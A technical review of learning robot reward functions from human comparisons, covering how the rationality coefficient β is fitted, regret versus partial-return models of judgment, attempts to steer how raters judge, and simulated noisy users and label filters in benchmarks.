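Suppose the drinks robot wants to know whether a customer minds when its arm passes close to the pan handle. It asks ten questions in which the two routes differ only in that respect. The return gap is 1 if the customer minds and 0 if they don't, and the robot starts out considering both equally likely. This customer does mind, but picks the wider route only eight times out of ten. The β that best fits these answers is about 1.4. The robot's conclusion depends on the β it assumes:

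| Assumed β | Robot's final probability that the customer minds |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 69% |
| 1.4 | 87% |
| 3 | 61% |
| 5 | 4% |

If β is set much too low, the robot learns slowly but still favors the correct conclusion. But if β is 5, its model predicts that a customer who minds will make fewer than one mistake in a hundred comparisons. When such a customer makes two mistakes in ten, the robot therefore assigns a 96% probability to the customer not minding.

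Ghosal and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a person makes a mistake on a pair with return gap g, the probability of that answer under the true reward function is at most exp(−βg), which shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. A few mistakes can therefore outweigh many correct answers.

They also argue that if people never make mistakes, no reward function explains their answers better than the true one, whatever the value of β. This isn't always true, because a reward function that exaggerates the gap between two trajectories' rewards can explain a correct answer better. For example, if the true gap is 1 and β = 1, the true reward function gives the correct answer a 73% probability, while one that puts the gap at 3 gives it 95%. The case for caution still stands, because the true reward function gives a correct choice between two trajectories at least a 50% probability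 however low the assumed β is, but the probability it gives a mistake can fall almost to zero if the assumed β is high.

In the study's simulations, learning with a fitted β worked far better than learning with the default β = 1 when users were much less reliable than the default assumed. When users were more reliable than that, the default did little harm. This is consistent with the human comparisons, where fitting β showed no benefit, since people who were nearly always right probably had a β above 1.

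Guessing low has two drawbacks. In the simulations, underestimating β made the learned reward values less accurate, though it hardly affected the learner's behaviour. A low guess can also lead the learner to ask for the wrong feedback. In one simulation, β was 10 for comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations, and a learner that assumed 1 for both chose its questions poorly because it underestimated how reliable the comparisons were.

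### Biases that a lower β can and cannot absorb

The preference model treats mistakes as random, but people also make systematic ones. Ghosal and colleagues simulated users with three kinds of bias. Some users cared too little about later rewards, some cared mostly about the most intense moments, and some were too optimistic or too pessimistic about the chance of good outcomes.

Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations with the first two biases but not with optimism or pessimism. When simulated users were both short-sighted and drawn to intense moments, the learner with β = 1 lost 37% of the possible improvement over random behaviour. Fitting β cut the loss to 11%, and a learner given the exact biases lost 5%.

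Fitting β probably helps because a biased demonstration looks like one from a less reliable person. The fitted β is lower, which weakens the learner's conclusions but doesn't identify the direction of the mistakes. Fitting works best when the same β suits different reward functions, because the learner fits β on some and uses it on others. The fitted β stayed fairly constant for short-sighted users but varied more for optimists. Under very strong optimism, no reward function described the behaviour well at any β. Under extreme short-sightedness, many reward functions described it equally well, so the learner could not identify the right one.

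The study tested biased comparisons only from short-sighted users, who gave too little weight to the later part of each path. Fitting the rationality coefficient β helped substantially as long as the bias was not too strong. Misjudging the odds should matter less for comparisons, because both trajectories are complete and the person has nothing to predict.

A low β can also mean that the robot's reward function leaves something out. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) had 12 people push a robot arm to correct how it carried a cup. The researchers calculated β for each push several times, with different sets of features in the robot's model. If someone pushes the arm away from a person and the model has no feature for that distance, the effort looks pointless and the push gets a low β. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations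 and Physical Corrections* (2020) uses a low β as a sign that the robot's features may not capture what the person wants. The same could happen with comparisons. A customer who always picks the quieter route would get a low β from a robot that doesn't measure noise.

### Fitted values from other studies

Few studies report a β fitted to people's comparisons of trajectories, and some published noise values are settings of the learning program rather than measurements.

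| Task | Value | Reward scale | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving, plain comparisons | β = 1.6 | The study's own driving reward | Fitted in a small pilot |
| Simulated driving, with a follow-up question | β = 5.65 | The same | Fitted in the same pilot |
| Delivery van on a grid | 0.34 per dollar | Dollars earned or lost | Fitted to 1,812 answers from 50 people |
| Walking in an exoskeleton | Noise of 0.02 | A comfort score that typically varies by about 0.07 | Listed among the model's settings |

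The driving values come from Basu and colleagues' pilot, in which the questions also differed between the two conditions.

The van's coefficient of 0.34 comes from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), whose participants knew what every tile was worth. Driving over a brick tile instead of a plain one costs an extra dollar. With this coefficient, people would choose a path that is one dollar better about 58% of the time and one that is ten dollars better about 97% of the time, if the paths were otherwise equal. The researchers fitted the coefficient together with two other terms, for how promising the van's positions were at the start and end of each path, so it is not strictly a β for the standard model.

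Before fitting, the researchers also removed many careless answers by excluding 58 of the 143 participants for doing poorly on a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring to drive into a sheep, which costs 50 dollars. Mistakes between options that differ so much in value lower β sharply, so the unscreened group would probably have had a lower coefficient. The screening may also explain why adding a fixed chance of random answers didn't improve the model's predictions.

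In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019), people wore a robotic exoskeleton and compared ways of walking by comfort. Models of this kind usually divide the difference in score by the noise value, so a noise value of 0.02 corresponds to a β of very roughly 50. A gap of 1 would be enormous on this comfort scale, so the higher β doesn't mean these people were 150 times as reliable as the ones judging vans. Bıyık gives noise values of 0.02 to 0.06 for other exoskeleton experiments.

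Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also chose a reward scale for each group of participants, which has the same effect as fitting β, but they show the results only in charts. Researchers could make such values comparable by reporting how often people with the fitted β would be right on a typical pair from the study.

### A different β for each person or question

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, give each teacher a separate β but assume that the learner knows these values in advance. They find that a less reliable teacher can be more informative. Someone with a β of 50 picks the better of two trajectories more than 99% of the time whether the gap in reward is 0.1 or 1, so their answers show little beyond which is better. Someone with a β of 1 picks it 52% of the time when the gap is 0.1 and 73% when it is 1. After enough answers, the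 learner can estimate the size of the gap from how often this person is wrong.

Reliability can also vary with the subject of the question. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) extended a standard benchmark to include teachers who know more about some parts of a task than others. *Asking Smarter Questions* gives every feature its own β in each question. When its robot asks a person to concentrate on distance from people, it sets β for the other features to 0, assuming the person ignores them. The researchers chose these values rather than fitting them. If a participant still rejects a trajectory because the coffee would spill, the robot takes the answer as evidence about distance.

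### Estimating β without a known reward

Ghosal and colleagues suggest that a learner could skip calibration and estimate β while considering many possible reward functions at once. The learner would still have to set the reward scale by convention.

With several raters, the learner can at least compare them. If one rater picks the better trajectory of a pair 88% of the time and another does so 73% of the time, the first rater's β is twice the second's under the standard model, whatever the difference in reward between the trajectories. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates rewards and each worker's β together. Its β is 1 for a reliable worker, 0 for one who answers at random and −1 for one who systematically picks the worse option. After each round of fitting, it rescales the rewards to a standard spread and adjusts every β to match. Reversing the sign of all the rewards and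 all the βs would leave every prediction unchanged, so fitting also requires some basis for assuming that most workers are not picking the worse option.

This approach fails if β can differ freely between pairs, because the answers to any one pair could then come from a small difference in reward judged reliably or a large one judged unreliably. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that more answers of the same kind can't resolve this ambiguity. If people may also favour one option by default, such as the one on the left, any reward function can be made to fit the answers perfectly. Researchers who let β vary between pairs therefore have to restrict how it varies or collect another kind of data.

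Researchers could ask people to judge single trajectories against fixed standards. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), which deals with written responses rather than robots, proves that two such standards are enough to separate an item's average score from the noise in people's judgments. Suppose "acceptable" means a score above 0 and "good" means a score above 1. If 84% of judgments call a movement acceptable and 50% call it good, then under the paper's bell-curve model, its average score is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

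Researchers can also use money to fix the scale. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) shows in theory how to estimate a person's β by attaching known payments to the options. Suppose a customer picks the route around the stove 73% of the time. If a one-dollar reward for choosing the other route brings this down to 50%, the customer values the route around the stove at one dollar more than the other, and β is 1 per dollar. Researchers could compare β across robot tasks if a dollar matters about equally to the people in each study.

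## When consistent answers look like noise in the delivery task

Someone who consistently follows a rule other than comparing returns can get a low β without making any mistakes. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested one such rule in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, the source of the delivery van figure in the previous section. They found that people judge a short clip partly by where the van ends up, which the clip's return does not include.

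### Two ways to judge a segment

The paper calls the reward collected during a segment its partial return, because the task usually continues after the segment ends. The partial return model is the standard preference model applied to segments. In this model, nothing before or after the segment affects the answer.

The regret model also counts the robot's prospects at both ends of the clip. Let V(start) be the most reward the robot could still collect from the position where the segment begins, and V(end) the most it could still collect from the position where the segment ends. If every action has a predictable result,

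regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end)).

The part in brackets is the best total still possible once the robot has made these moves, so regret is the reward that the moves gave up. It is 0 if every move was the best available, and positive otherwise. The formula for choices keeps its shape but now favours the segment with the lower regret:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(regret(B) − regret(A))))

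Suppose the drinks robot loses 1 point for every second it takes to reach the customer. Two clips, each 2 seconds long, begin when it is 6 seconds away. In one it drives towards the customer, and in the other it drives away.

| | Drives towards the customer | Drives away |
|---|---|---|
| V(start) | −6 | −6 |
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| V(end) | −4 | −8 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

Under the partial return model, each clip has a 50% chance of being picked, whatever β is. Under the regret model with β at 1, the clip of the robot driving towards the customer has a 98% chance. If the partial return model were right, someone would pick that clip 20 times out of 20 only by chance, with a probability of about one in a million.

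If the robot driving away also picks up an empty glass worth 1 point, its clip has the higher partial return (−1 against −2) but still has the higher regret (3 against 0). Someone who always picks the robot driving towards the customer then has a label accuracy of 0% by partial return and 100% by regret.

Suppose the two rules agree on half of a study's pairs and disagree on the other half, and every pair has the same gap in partial return. This person would then have a label accuracy of 50% and a fitted β of 0, the same as someone who answered at random.

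The two rules always agree when both trajectories start in the same position and run until the task is over, because V(start) is then the same for both and V(end) is 0. The problem therefore doesn't affect comparisons between whole routes past the stove, but it can affect comparisons between short clips. In a walking task, one clip might show a robot getting up from the floor and another an upright robot starting to topple. The toppling robot may collect more reward within the clip, but a viewer who thinks about the next few seconds may still prefer the clip of the robot getting up.

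### What people chose in the delivery task

In the delivery task, a van moves around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 dollars and hitting a sheep costs 50, and either one ends the task. Each move costs 1 dollar on plain road and 2 on brick. A coin on a tile adds 1 dollar, and a roadblock takes 1 away.

Participants learned these amounts and drove the van on practice maps. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, most of them three moves long. They could answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The researchers counted "same" as half a vote for each segment and discarded "can't tell".

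The exclusions described in the previous section left 1,812 answers from 50 people. If each person answered at least 40 questions, at least 188 answers (9%) are missing from this total, presumably because people chose "can't tell".

Knox and colleagues fitted each model's reward scale on nine tenths of the answers, used it to predict the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted every answer. They scored the predictions by their average loss, which is the log-likelihood per answer with its sign reversed, so lower is better:

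| Preference model | Loss | Average probability per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Partial return, V(start) and V(end), each with its own weight | 0.548 | 58% |

The regret model improved on a coin flip about 1.6 times as much as the partial return model did. Neither predicts people well, partly because neither allows for ties, so neither can score better than a coin flip on a "same" answer. The difference between the models is probably larger than it would be on random pairs, because the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree.

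A second analysis gives better evidence that the mismatches are not random. The researchers took pairs with the same gap in partial return, either 1 or 2 dollars, and checked whether people's choices depended on how much the van's prospects had changed during each clip. If people judged by partial return and made random errors, their choices would not depend on this change. The correlation was at least 0.3 for both gaps (p < 0.0001).

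The weights in the table's last model show how closely people followed each rule. Relative to a weight of 1 on money earned during the clip, people put a weight of 0.94 on the van's prospects at the end and 0.53 on its prospects at the start. Both weights would be 1 for someone who judged purely by regret and 0 for someone who judged purely by partial return. People seem to have accounted almost fully for the van's prospects at the end but only about half for its prospects at the start.

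The data can't show whether each person was consistent. The 1,812 answers cover 1,245 different pairs, or about one and a half answers per pair, which is too few to distinguish carelessness from a rule the models don't capture.

### A bad robot trained on good answers

The choice of model also affected how well the van performed. With only the first batch of answers, about four fifths of the final set, the partial return model produced a van that did worse than one moving at random. The regret model always produced a van that came close to the best possible performance. Both models used the same answers, so noise in the answers cannot explain the difference.

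Knox and colleagues trace the failure to the use of partial return. Adding the same amount to the reward for every move doesn't change any comparison between segments of equal length, because both totals shift equally. These comparisons therefore can't distinguish a reward function in which each move costs 1 dollar from one in which it earns 1 dollar. If moves earn money under the learned reward function, the best plan is to drive forever without delivering anything.

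To help the partial return model, the researchers collected a second batch that included pairs in which one segment ended earlier than the other. Both learners came close to the best possible performance with the full set of answers, but the learner that assumed regret did so more often with smaller sets.

### Judging by what the viewer expects

Regret is a flawed description of people because it assumes they can recognize the best move, and the researchers designed the delivery task to make that hard from most positions. Regret also ignores luck. It counts buying a lottery ticket as a mistake even if the ticket wins, whereas partial return counts the winning purchase as a success. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on the instructions they are given.

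*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) describes a related rule called bootstrapped return, which adds a value for the segment's final position to the segment's reward. That value can reflect what the person expects the robot to do next, even if that isn't perfect behavior. Two people who want the same thing can therefore disagree. If a clip ends with the drinks robot's gripper between two full glasses, one viewer may trust the robot's aim and expect it to finish the job, while another expects it to spill something.

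*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports a human study in which people's beliefs about a robot or program's abilities significantly affected their preferences, and simple interventions could change those beliefs. A person who sees the robot spill a drink halfway through a session might therefore have a good reason to reverse an earlier answer, but a consistency check would count the reversal as a contradiction.

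### Three attempts to change the rule

If people don't judge by the rule that the learner assumes, researchers can change the learner or try to change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (final version 2026) tried to change how people judge in the delivery task. In each experiment, they steered one group towards partial return and another towards regret, and used a third as a control.

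In the first experiment, 39 people saw each path's score, which is its partial return. Another 43 saw each path's regret, labelled "opportunity cost", and the two numbers used to calculate it. The 42 people in the control group saw only the paths. The researchers did not tell anyone to use the numbers.

In the second experiment, with ten people per group, the researchers taught participants to calculate either the "score so far" or the "biggest possible final score". Because the paths in each pair started in the same place, the second quantity ranks them in the same order as regret does. Participants worked through an example and practised on twelve pairs with feedback. The question in the main task then named the quantity they had learned, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the training from that of the wording.

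The third experiment changed only the wording of the question, with nine people per group. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" Another group was asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which was meant to suggest partial return, and another was asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which was meant to suggest regret.

In a follow-up to the training experiment, participants learned a rule in the van task and then judged paths of a spaceship with different rewards. The next table shows the share of answers that matched each rule in the control group and in the group the researchers steered towards that rule.

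| Intervention | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed quantities | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new task | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Reworded question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

All four changes towards partial return were statistically significant. For regret, only the display and the training in the same task had a significant effect, possibly because the control groups already followed regret more closely, which left less room for improvement. In the spaceship task, people trained on regret also found it harder to stay focused than people trained on partial return. The researchers suspect that these participants were tired from learning a difficult rule and then a new task.

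The significance tests compare individual answers, although each person gave about 50. With nine or ten people per group, a few unusual participants could shift the result by several points. This could explain the 7-point rise in the training experiment's regret group, but it is unlikely to explain the 22- and 26-point rises towards partial return.

The effect of wording is also hard to predict. In another follow-up, the map had tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so good decisions could turn out badly. The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about where the van ended up. The answers did not move significantly towards judging paths by where the van ended up, but they did move significantly towards regret.

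Training also made people more willing to answer. Out of 500 questions per group, the control group answered "can't tell" 27 times, compared with 9 times for the group trained on regret and 3 times for the group trained on partial return.

### The same answers with two error rates

A reported error rate can depend heavily on the rule used to score the answers. In the training experiment, the same answers from the ten people in the control group contradicted partial return 46% of the time and regret 31% of the time, with both calculated from the same reward function. A researcher who used partial return would conclude that people were close to guessing, while one who used regret would conclude that they were right more than two thirds of the time.

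A study that reports an error rate for short clips should therefore also state the reward function and the rule that turns rewards into a correct answer. Most studies state only the reward function and assume the rule is partial return. Their error rates may still accurately measure how often people depart from the learner's formula, which is what matters for that learner, but they are less reliable as measures of human carelessness.

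After training, about a quarter of people's answers still contradicted the rule they had practised. Training removes much of the doubt about which rule they meant to use, so these mismatches are probably closer to real mistakes, although some could be "same" answers on pairs with a small difference. The researchers excluded 19 of the 49 participants in this experiment and 33 of the 60 in the rewording experiment, so those who remained were unusually careful.

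### Whether the display changes what is measured

In all three main experiments, the answers that best fitted each rule came from the group that the researchers had steered towards it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that this didn't happen simply because the interventions taught people the reward function better. They point out that participants had already passed a test on the reward function, and that knowing it better should have made a group's answers fit both rules better.

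That reply doesn't answer a larger objection. A person who sees two scores can pick the higher one without watching the van, so the display may have replaced the judgment instead of making it easier.

Participants' ratings suggest that some of them were following a rule they didn't agree with. After the training experiment, the researchers asked how often people had agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. The group trained on partial return had a lower apparent error rate than its control group, but its answers may have been further from what its members thought was good driving.

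Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that they changed only how people turn rewards into answers, not the rewards themselves. Their experiments can't test this, because participants took their rewards from the researchers' instructions. If the reward function is private, as with someone's feelings about a detour round the stove, researchers have no score to display. They could still train people or reword the question, but nobody could check whether this had made the answers more accurate or changed the person's opinion.

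*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. It draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no real opinion about, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Such answers change from one occasion to the next and do not predict behaviour. According to the paper, people probably do have stable preferences when one option is clearly better. A display or a leading question is most likely to create an opinion when the options are nearly tied, and the same concern applies to displays of feature values beside robot videos.

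More consistent answers did not always produce a van that drove better. Training people towards partial return made their answers fit the partial-return model much better, but a learner that assumed this model still did poorly with those answers. Too few of the random pairs in this experiment had one path that finished early. When the researchers added 50 such pairs with computer-generated answers, the learner did better.

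### Mini-golf and the shape of the reward function

In the delivery task, the researchers knew the reward function but were unsure how people used it. A learner can also treat a clear preference as noise because its reward function has the wrong shape. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) studied this with a Fetch robot playing a version of mini-golf with eight targets. The robot controlled only the speed and angle of its shots and had no information about where the targets were.

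Suppose a player's favourite target is straight ahead. The player prefers a straight shot to one aimed 10 degrees left and to one aimed 10 degrees right. If a linear reward function, the usual weighted sum of features, ranks the straight shot above the left one, it must rank the right one above the straight one. Any nonzero weight on angle therefore gets one of the two answers wrong, and a weight of zero predicts a coin flip for both. The player's answers are consistent, but no linear reward function of speed and angle can rank a target near the middle highest.

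The researchers compared a linear reward function with a Gaussian process, a flexible model that assumes only that similar shots have similar rewards. Ten users each gave the targets different scores from 2 to 9 and then answered 50 questions in shuffled order. Each of the three methods in the next table learned from 15 of these questions. The researchers used the remaining 5, chosen at random, to test how well the learned reward functions predicted the user's answers. Users also rated the shot that each method ranked best, on a scale from 1 to 9.

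| Reward function | How the robot chose questions | Accuracy on test questions | Rating of the final shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | Information gain | 74% | 6.9 |
| Linear | Information gain | 62% | 3.4 |
| Flexible | At random | 62% | 5.1 |

If every wrong prediction is counted as a user error, users erred on 38% of the test questions under the linear model but only 26% under the flexible one, even though their answers were the same. Bıyık and colleagues report this difference as significant (p < 0.05), but the evidence for it is thin. Ten users answered 5 test questions each, and of those 50 answers the linear model predicted 31 correctly and the flexible one 37.

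The methods also differed in more than the shape of the reward function. The flexible model did no better than the linear one when it learned from random questions, so its higher accuracy also depended on asking good questions. The ratings show more clearly that the linear model generally failed to learn the shot the user wanted, though it sometimes did well when the user's favourite target was near the edge.

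The remaining 26% mixes users' mistakes with what the robot could not learn from 15 questions. The researchers could have separated the two, because users had written down their scores before answering. Whenever both shots in a question reached a target, comparing the answer with that user's scores would have shown whether it was a mistake, without using a learned reward function.

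## How simulated users differ from real ones

The mini-golf study needed only 50 answers from each person, but tests of learning algorithms often need far more. In *Residual Reward Models*, one training run for a simulated robot arm uses up to 5,000 answers, and the researchers repeated each test ten times. At ten seconds per answer, one person would need almost 140 hours to complete all ten runs for one method on one task. Most researchers therefore use simulated users.

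*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) set out the rules that many simulated users still follow. Earlier researchers had mostly used a simulated user that never made mistakes, which Lee and colleagues considered unrealistic. They added five simulated users, each with one flaw, to find out which flaws harm learning.

### Six simulated users

- The **perfect** user always picks the segment with the higher return.
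- The **probabilistic** user follows the standard preference model with β = 1.
- The **mistaken** user works out the right answer but gives the opposite one 10% of the time.
- The **short-sighted** user gives each step of a segment only 0.9 times the weight of the step after it, then picks the segment with the higher weighted total.
- The **skipping** user declines to answer if both returns are below a threshold, and otherwise answers perfectly.
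- The **tie-giving** user says "about equal" if the gap in return is below a threshold, and otherwise answers perfectly.

The next table applies these rules to three made-up pairs. The threshold is a return of 10 for the user who skips and a gap of 1 for the user who gives ties.

| Simulated user | Close pair (returns 12 and 11.9) | Clear pair (12 and 9) | Clear pair of poor movements (4 and 1) |
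|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Right | Right | Right |
| Probabilistic | Wrong 48% of the time | Wrong 5% of the time | Wrong 5% of the time |
| Mistaken | Wrong 10% of the time | Wrong 10% of the time | Wrong 10% of the time |
| Skipping | Right | Right | Skips |
| Tie-giving | "About equal" | Right | Right |
| Short-sighted | Depends on when the rewards came | Depends on when the rewards came | Depends on when the rewards came |

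The probabilistic user makes most of its mistakes on close pairs, as people did when Mu and colleagues varied the return gap. The mistaken user is as likely to be wrong about a clear pair as about a close one, like someone who occasionally presses the wrong key. A user with both flaws would be wrong 48% of the time on the close pair and 14% on the clear ones.

Asking the same question twice would also help tell these users apart. The probabilistic user would contradict itself mostly on close pairs. The mistaken user would contradict itself 18% of the time on any pair, and the other four never would.

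The skipping user declines to compare two movements only when both have low returns. It therefore skips two poor movements even when one is clearly better, but answers when two good movements are nearly equal. Lee and colleagues at one point describe it as skipping pairs with similar behaviour, but their rule doesn't test for similarity.

The short-sighted user in *B-Pref* gives most weight to the end of a clip: in a 50-step clip, the last ten steps get about 65% of the weight. Ghosal and colleagues' short-sighted users had the opposite bias. The *B-Pref* user also ignores what might happen after the clip ends, which people in the delivery task took into account.

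With β set to 1, the probabilistic user is also noisier in some tasks than in others. For 50-step segments, a gap of 2% of the maximum return is 10 points in *B-Pref*'s sweeping task and 1 point in its walking task. At that gap, the user picks the worse segment about once in 22,000 answers in sweeping and 27% of the time in walking.

### What the six users suggested about learning

Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. The methods learned fairly well from simulated users who answered perfectly, skipped questions or gave ties, but often poorly from those who made mistakes or answered probabilistically. With a four-legged robot, which was harder to train, ties and skips were more useful than a full set of perfect answers.

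Choosing questions by disagreement also worked well for that robot, even though the user who gave ties called more of those pairs equal. Mu and colleagues found something similar with skips.

These results encouraged researchers to look for methods that tolerate wrong answers. *Residual Reward Models* tested two methods with the mistaken user on a button-pressing task. An existing method succeeded in 16% of attempts when 10% of the labels were wrong, and in 2% when 15% were wrong. The paper's own method, which starts from a rough hand-written reward, succeeded in 99% and 46%.

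*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* also combines the flaws, randomly picking one of the five from *B-Pref* for each label. This changes 16% of the labels at one setting and 28% at another. Its simulated users rate single clips as good or bad, and each has its own weights for qualities such as stability and energy efficiency. But because the flaw is picked separately for each label, the users don't have consistent judging habits. A user can be short-sighted for one clip and careful for the next, whereas a real person who watches only the end of each clip will probably keep doing so.

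### Pen-turning labels that contradict the reward

Comparisons with human labels show whether these flaws resemble people's. In an extreme case, the two sets of human pen-turning labels in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* contradicted the task's reward 60% and 55% of the time. The researchers treated these contradictions as noise and studied its effect by randomly flipping simulated labels in tasks with a four-legged robot. As the share of flipped labels approached 50%, the robot performed worse under both methods tested, and the researchers' own method lost much of its advantage. They conclude that poor labels were the main limit on the pen-turning results.

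However, random error alone cannot push the true rate at which viewers contradict the reward above 50%, and accidental mistakes move any rate towards 50%. For example, if viewers who judge by smoothness would contradict the reward in 60 of 100 pairs, pressing the wrong key in 10% of comparisons would lower the rate to 58%.

A rate well above one half therefore suggests a systematic cause. The viewers may have used a different criterion, or someone may have swapped the codes for "first" and "second" in the data. The rate could also reflect how ties were counted, which the paper doesn't specify. If 20 of 100 answers were "about equal" and counted as contradictions, guessing on the other 80 would add about 40 more, for a total of about 60.

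With 100 pairs each, the samples are too small to distinguish between these explanations or to rule out guessing in either set alone. If the two sets are independent, they contain 115 contradictions in 200 pairs, and guessing would produce a result at least this far from an even split about 4% of the time. That is modest evidence of a different criterion, whereas a contradiction rate of 60% over 1,000 pairs would be strong evidence.

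The robot hands did better than these rates might suggest. The paper's method scored 70 and 89 on the two datasets, and a competing method scored 76 and 75. If the labels had just been the right answers flipped at random, a learner should have gained almost nothing from them or been misled. The viewers' own criterion may also have favoured skilful movements, or the labels may have mattered little because the robots also learned from a fixed set of recorded movements.

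### Seven datasets with both kinds of label

In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained robots on simulated labels and on human labels for the same tasks. Their method, VOTP, needs only ten labelled pairs of videos per task. It compares these videos with thousands of unlabelled ones and uses the similarities to predict which of two unlabelled clips a person would prefer. It then learns a reward function from both the original and the predicted labels, and uses it to train the robot on recorded movements.

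The researchers also trained robots with a reward of zero for every action, so the robots could learn only from the recordings. The next table compares the results. Hopping and walking scores are on a standard scale, and arm scores are success rates in percent.

| Dataset | Simulated labels | Human labels | Reward of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping, partly expert recordings | 105.7 | 109.3 | 53.6 |
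| Walking, recordings from early training | 66.3 | 59.4 | 19.4 |
| Walking, partly expert recordings | 108.1 | 90.8 | 100.7 |
| Opening a door | 84.0 | 85.6 | 59.6 |
| Opening a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| Sliding a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 |
| Sweeping | 57.6 | 56.8 | 46.6 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 | 54.2 |

The average drop of about three points comes from the two walking datasets. On the other five, human labels did very slightly better overall. The 17-point drop on the partly expert walking recordings is large compared with the variation between the five training runs, but the 7-point drop on the other walking dataset is not.

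One possible reason is that the hopping and walking tasks reward moving forward without wasting energy, and viewers can't see energy use, whereas they can easily see whether a drawer is open. But the labellers also differed. The hopping, walking and pen-turning labels came from data released with Preference Transformer, a 2023 learning method, while Luu and colleagues recruited four people from outside robotics for the arm tasks. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the task from that of the labellers.

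Final scores are also a poor measure of label quality. On the partly expert walking recordings, a robot that received no reward at all scored 100.7, ten points more than one trained on human labels. The recordings were so good that imitating them was almost enough, and a slightly wrong reward function could lower the score. On the partly expert hopping recordings, the robot with no reward scored about half as much as one trained on either kind of label, so the labels helped. The size of a drop in score may therefore not match the number of wrong labels. Each task also had only ten pairs, so a single unusual answer makes up 10% of the data.

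The average also leaves out a dataset of hopping recordings from early in a robot's training. Luu and colleagues found that simulated labels, calculated from the reward, remained ineffective on this dataset even in large numbers. They used human labels instead, and the robot scored 91.1, slightly more than one trained directly on the programmed reward. They don't report VOTP's score with simulated labels on this dataset, but if it was below about 69, including the dataset would give human labels the higher average.

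People's answers were sometimes more useful than perfect ones, as in the first round of the walker study. A simulated user made by adding errors to perfect answers would miss these cases.

### Errors that depend on what people see

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* tests simulated users whose errors depend on the pair being compared. Some make more errors when two trajectories are similar, in either their raw measurements or a neural network's compressed description of them. Some are misled by how hard the robot drives its joints. Others get pairs wrong when the robot's learned reward function predicts similar returns for both trajectories (a "small margin"). Hybrid users combine this rule with one of the others.

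The researchers wanted to know whether RIME, a 2024 method for filtering out wrong labels, would fail on these errors. RIME compares each label with the current reward function's prediction, keeps labels that fit the prediction, and reverses some that strongly contradict it.

The filter's difficulty with close pairs follows from a short calculation. One way to measure how badly a label fits is to take −ln of the probability that the reward function gave to that answer. Suppose the function gives the better trajectory a 95% chance in a clear pair and a 52% chance in a close one:

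| | Right label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pair | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Close pair | 0.65 | 0.73 |

A filter can easily catch the wrong label on the clear pair, but on the close pair, right and wrong labels look almost the same. RIME should therefore be good at removing the mistaken user's errors on clear pairs and poor at removing errors that people make because two movements are hard to tell apart.

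Those errors may also do less damage, since a wrong answer about two nearly equal movements changes the learned reward only slightly. The results suggest that both effects matter. The next table shows the average return of robots trained with RIME when 30% of the labels were wrong:

| How the errors arise | Two-legged walking | Running | Four-legged walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
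| Similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Similar predicted returns | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Differences in joint effort | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Similar movements and predicted returns combined | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Random errors did the most harm in two-legged walking and the least in the other two tasks. Each figure is the average of five runs, which often differed by 100 points or more, so many of the differences between figures are uncertain.

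The paper also compares RIME with three methods that have no filter (PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE). RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases in the running task, 63% in two-legged walking and 56% in four-legged walking. The paper concludes that a method without a filter can outperform RIME in most settings. But if all four methods were equally good, each would fail to come first in 75% of cases. The percentages fit 32 cases per task, from eight kinds of error at four rates. If the researchers counted this way, RIME came first in 28 of 96 cases, or 29%, slightly more than the 25% expected if the methods were equally good. The filter clearly did badly in the running task, but these counts don't show that removing it would usually help.

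SURF often did worst of the four. It uses its own reward function to label extra pairs, which the researchers think may multiply a teacher's errors. VOTP compares videos instead, but it also extends a few labels to many pairs, so it could spread a human labeller's habits in a similar way.

### Error rules without human data

None of these error rules came from measurements of people, and some are implausible models of how people err. The rule for similar predicted returns reverses the correct answer for every one of the pairs whose predicted returns are closest. A person who couldn't see a difference would guess and be right about half the time. People also don't know the predicted returns, which may not match what they see. Early in training, the robot's reward function may rate two movements as equal when any viewer could see that one robot has fallen over.

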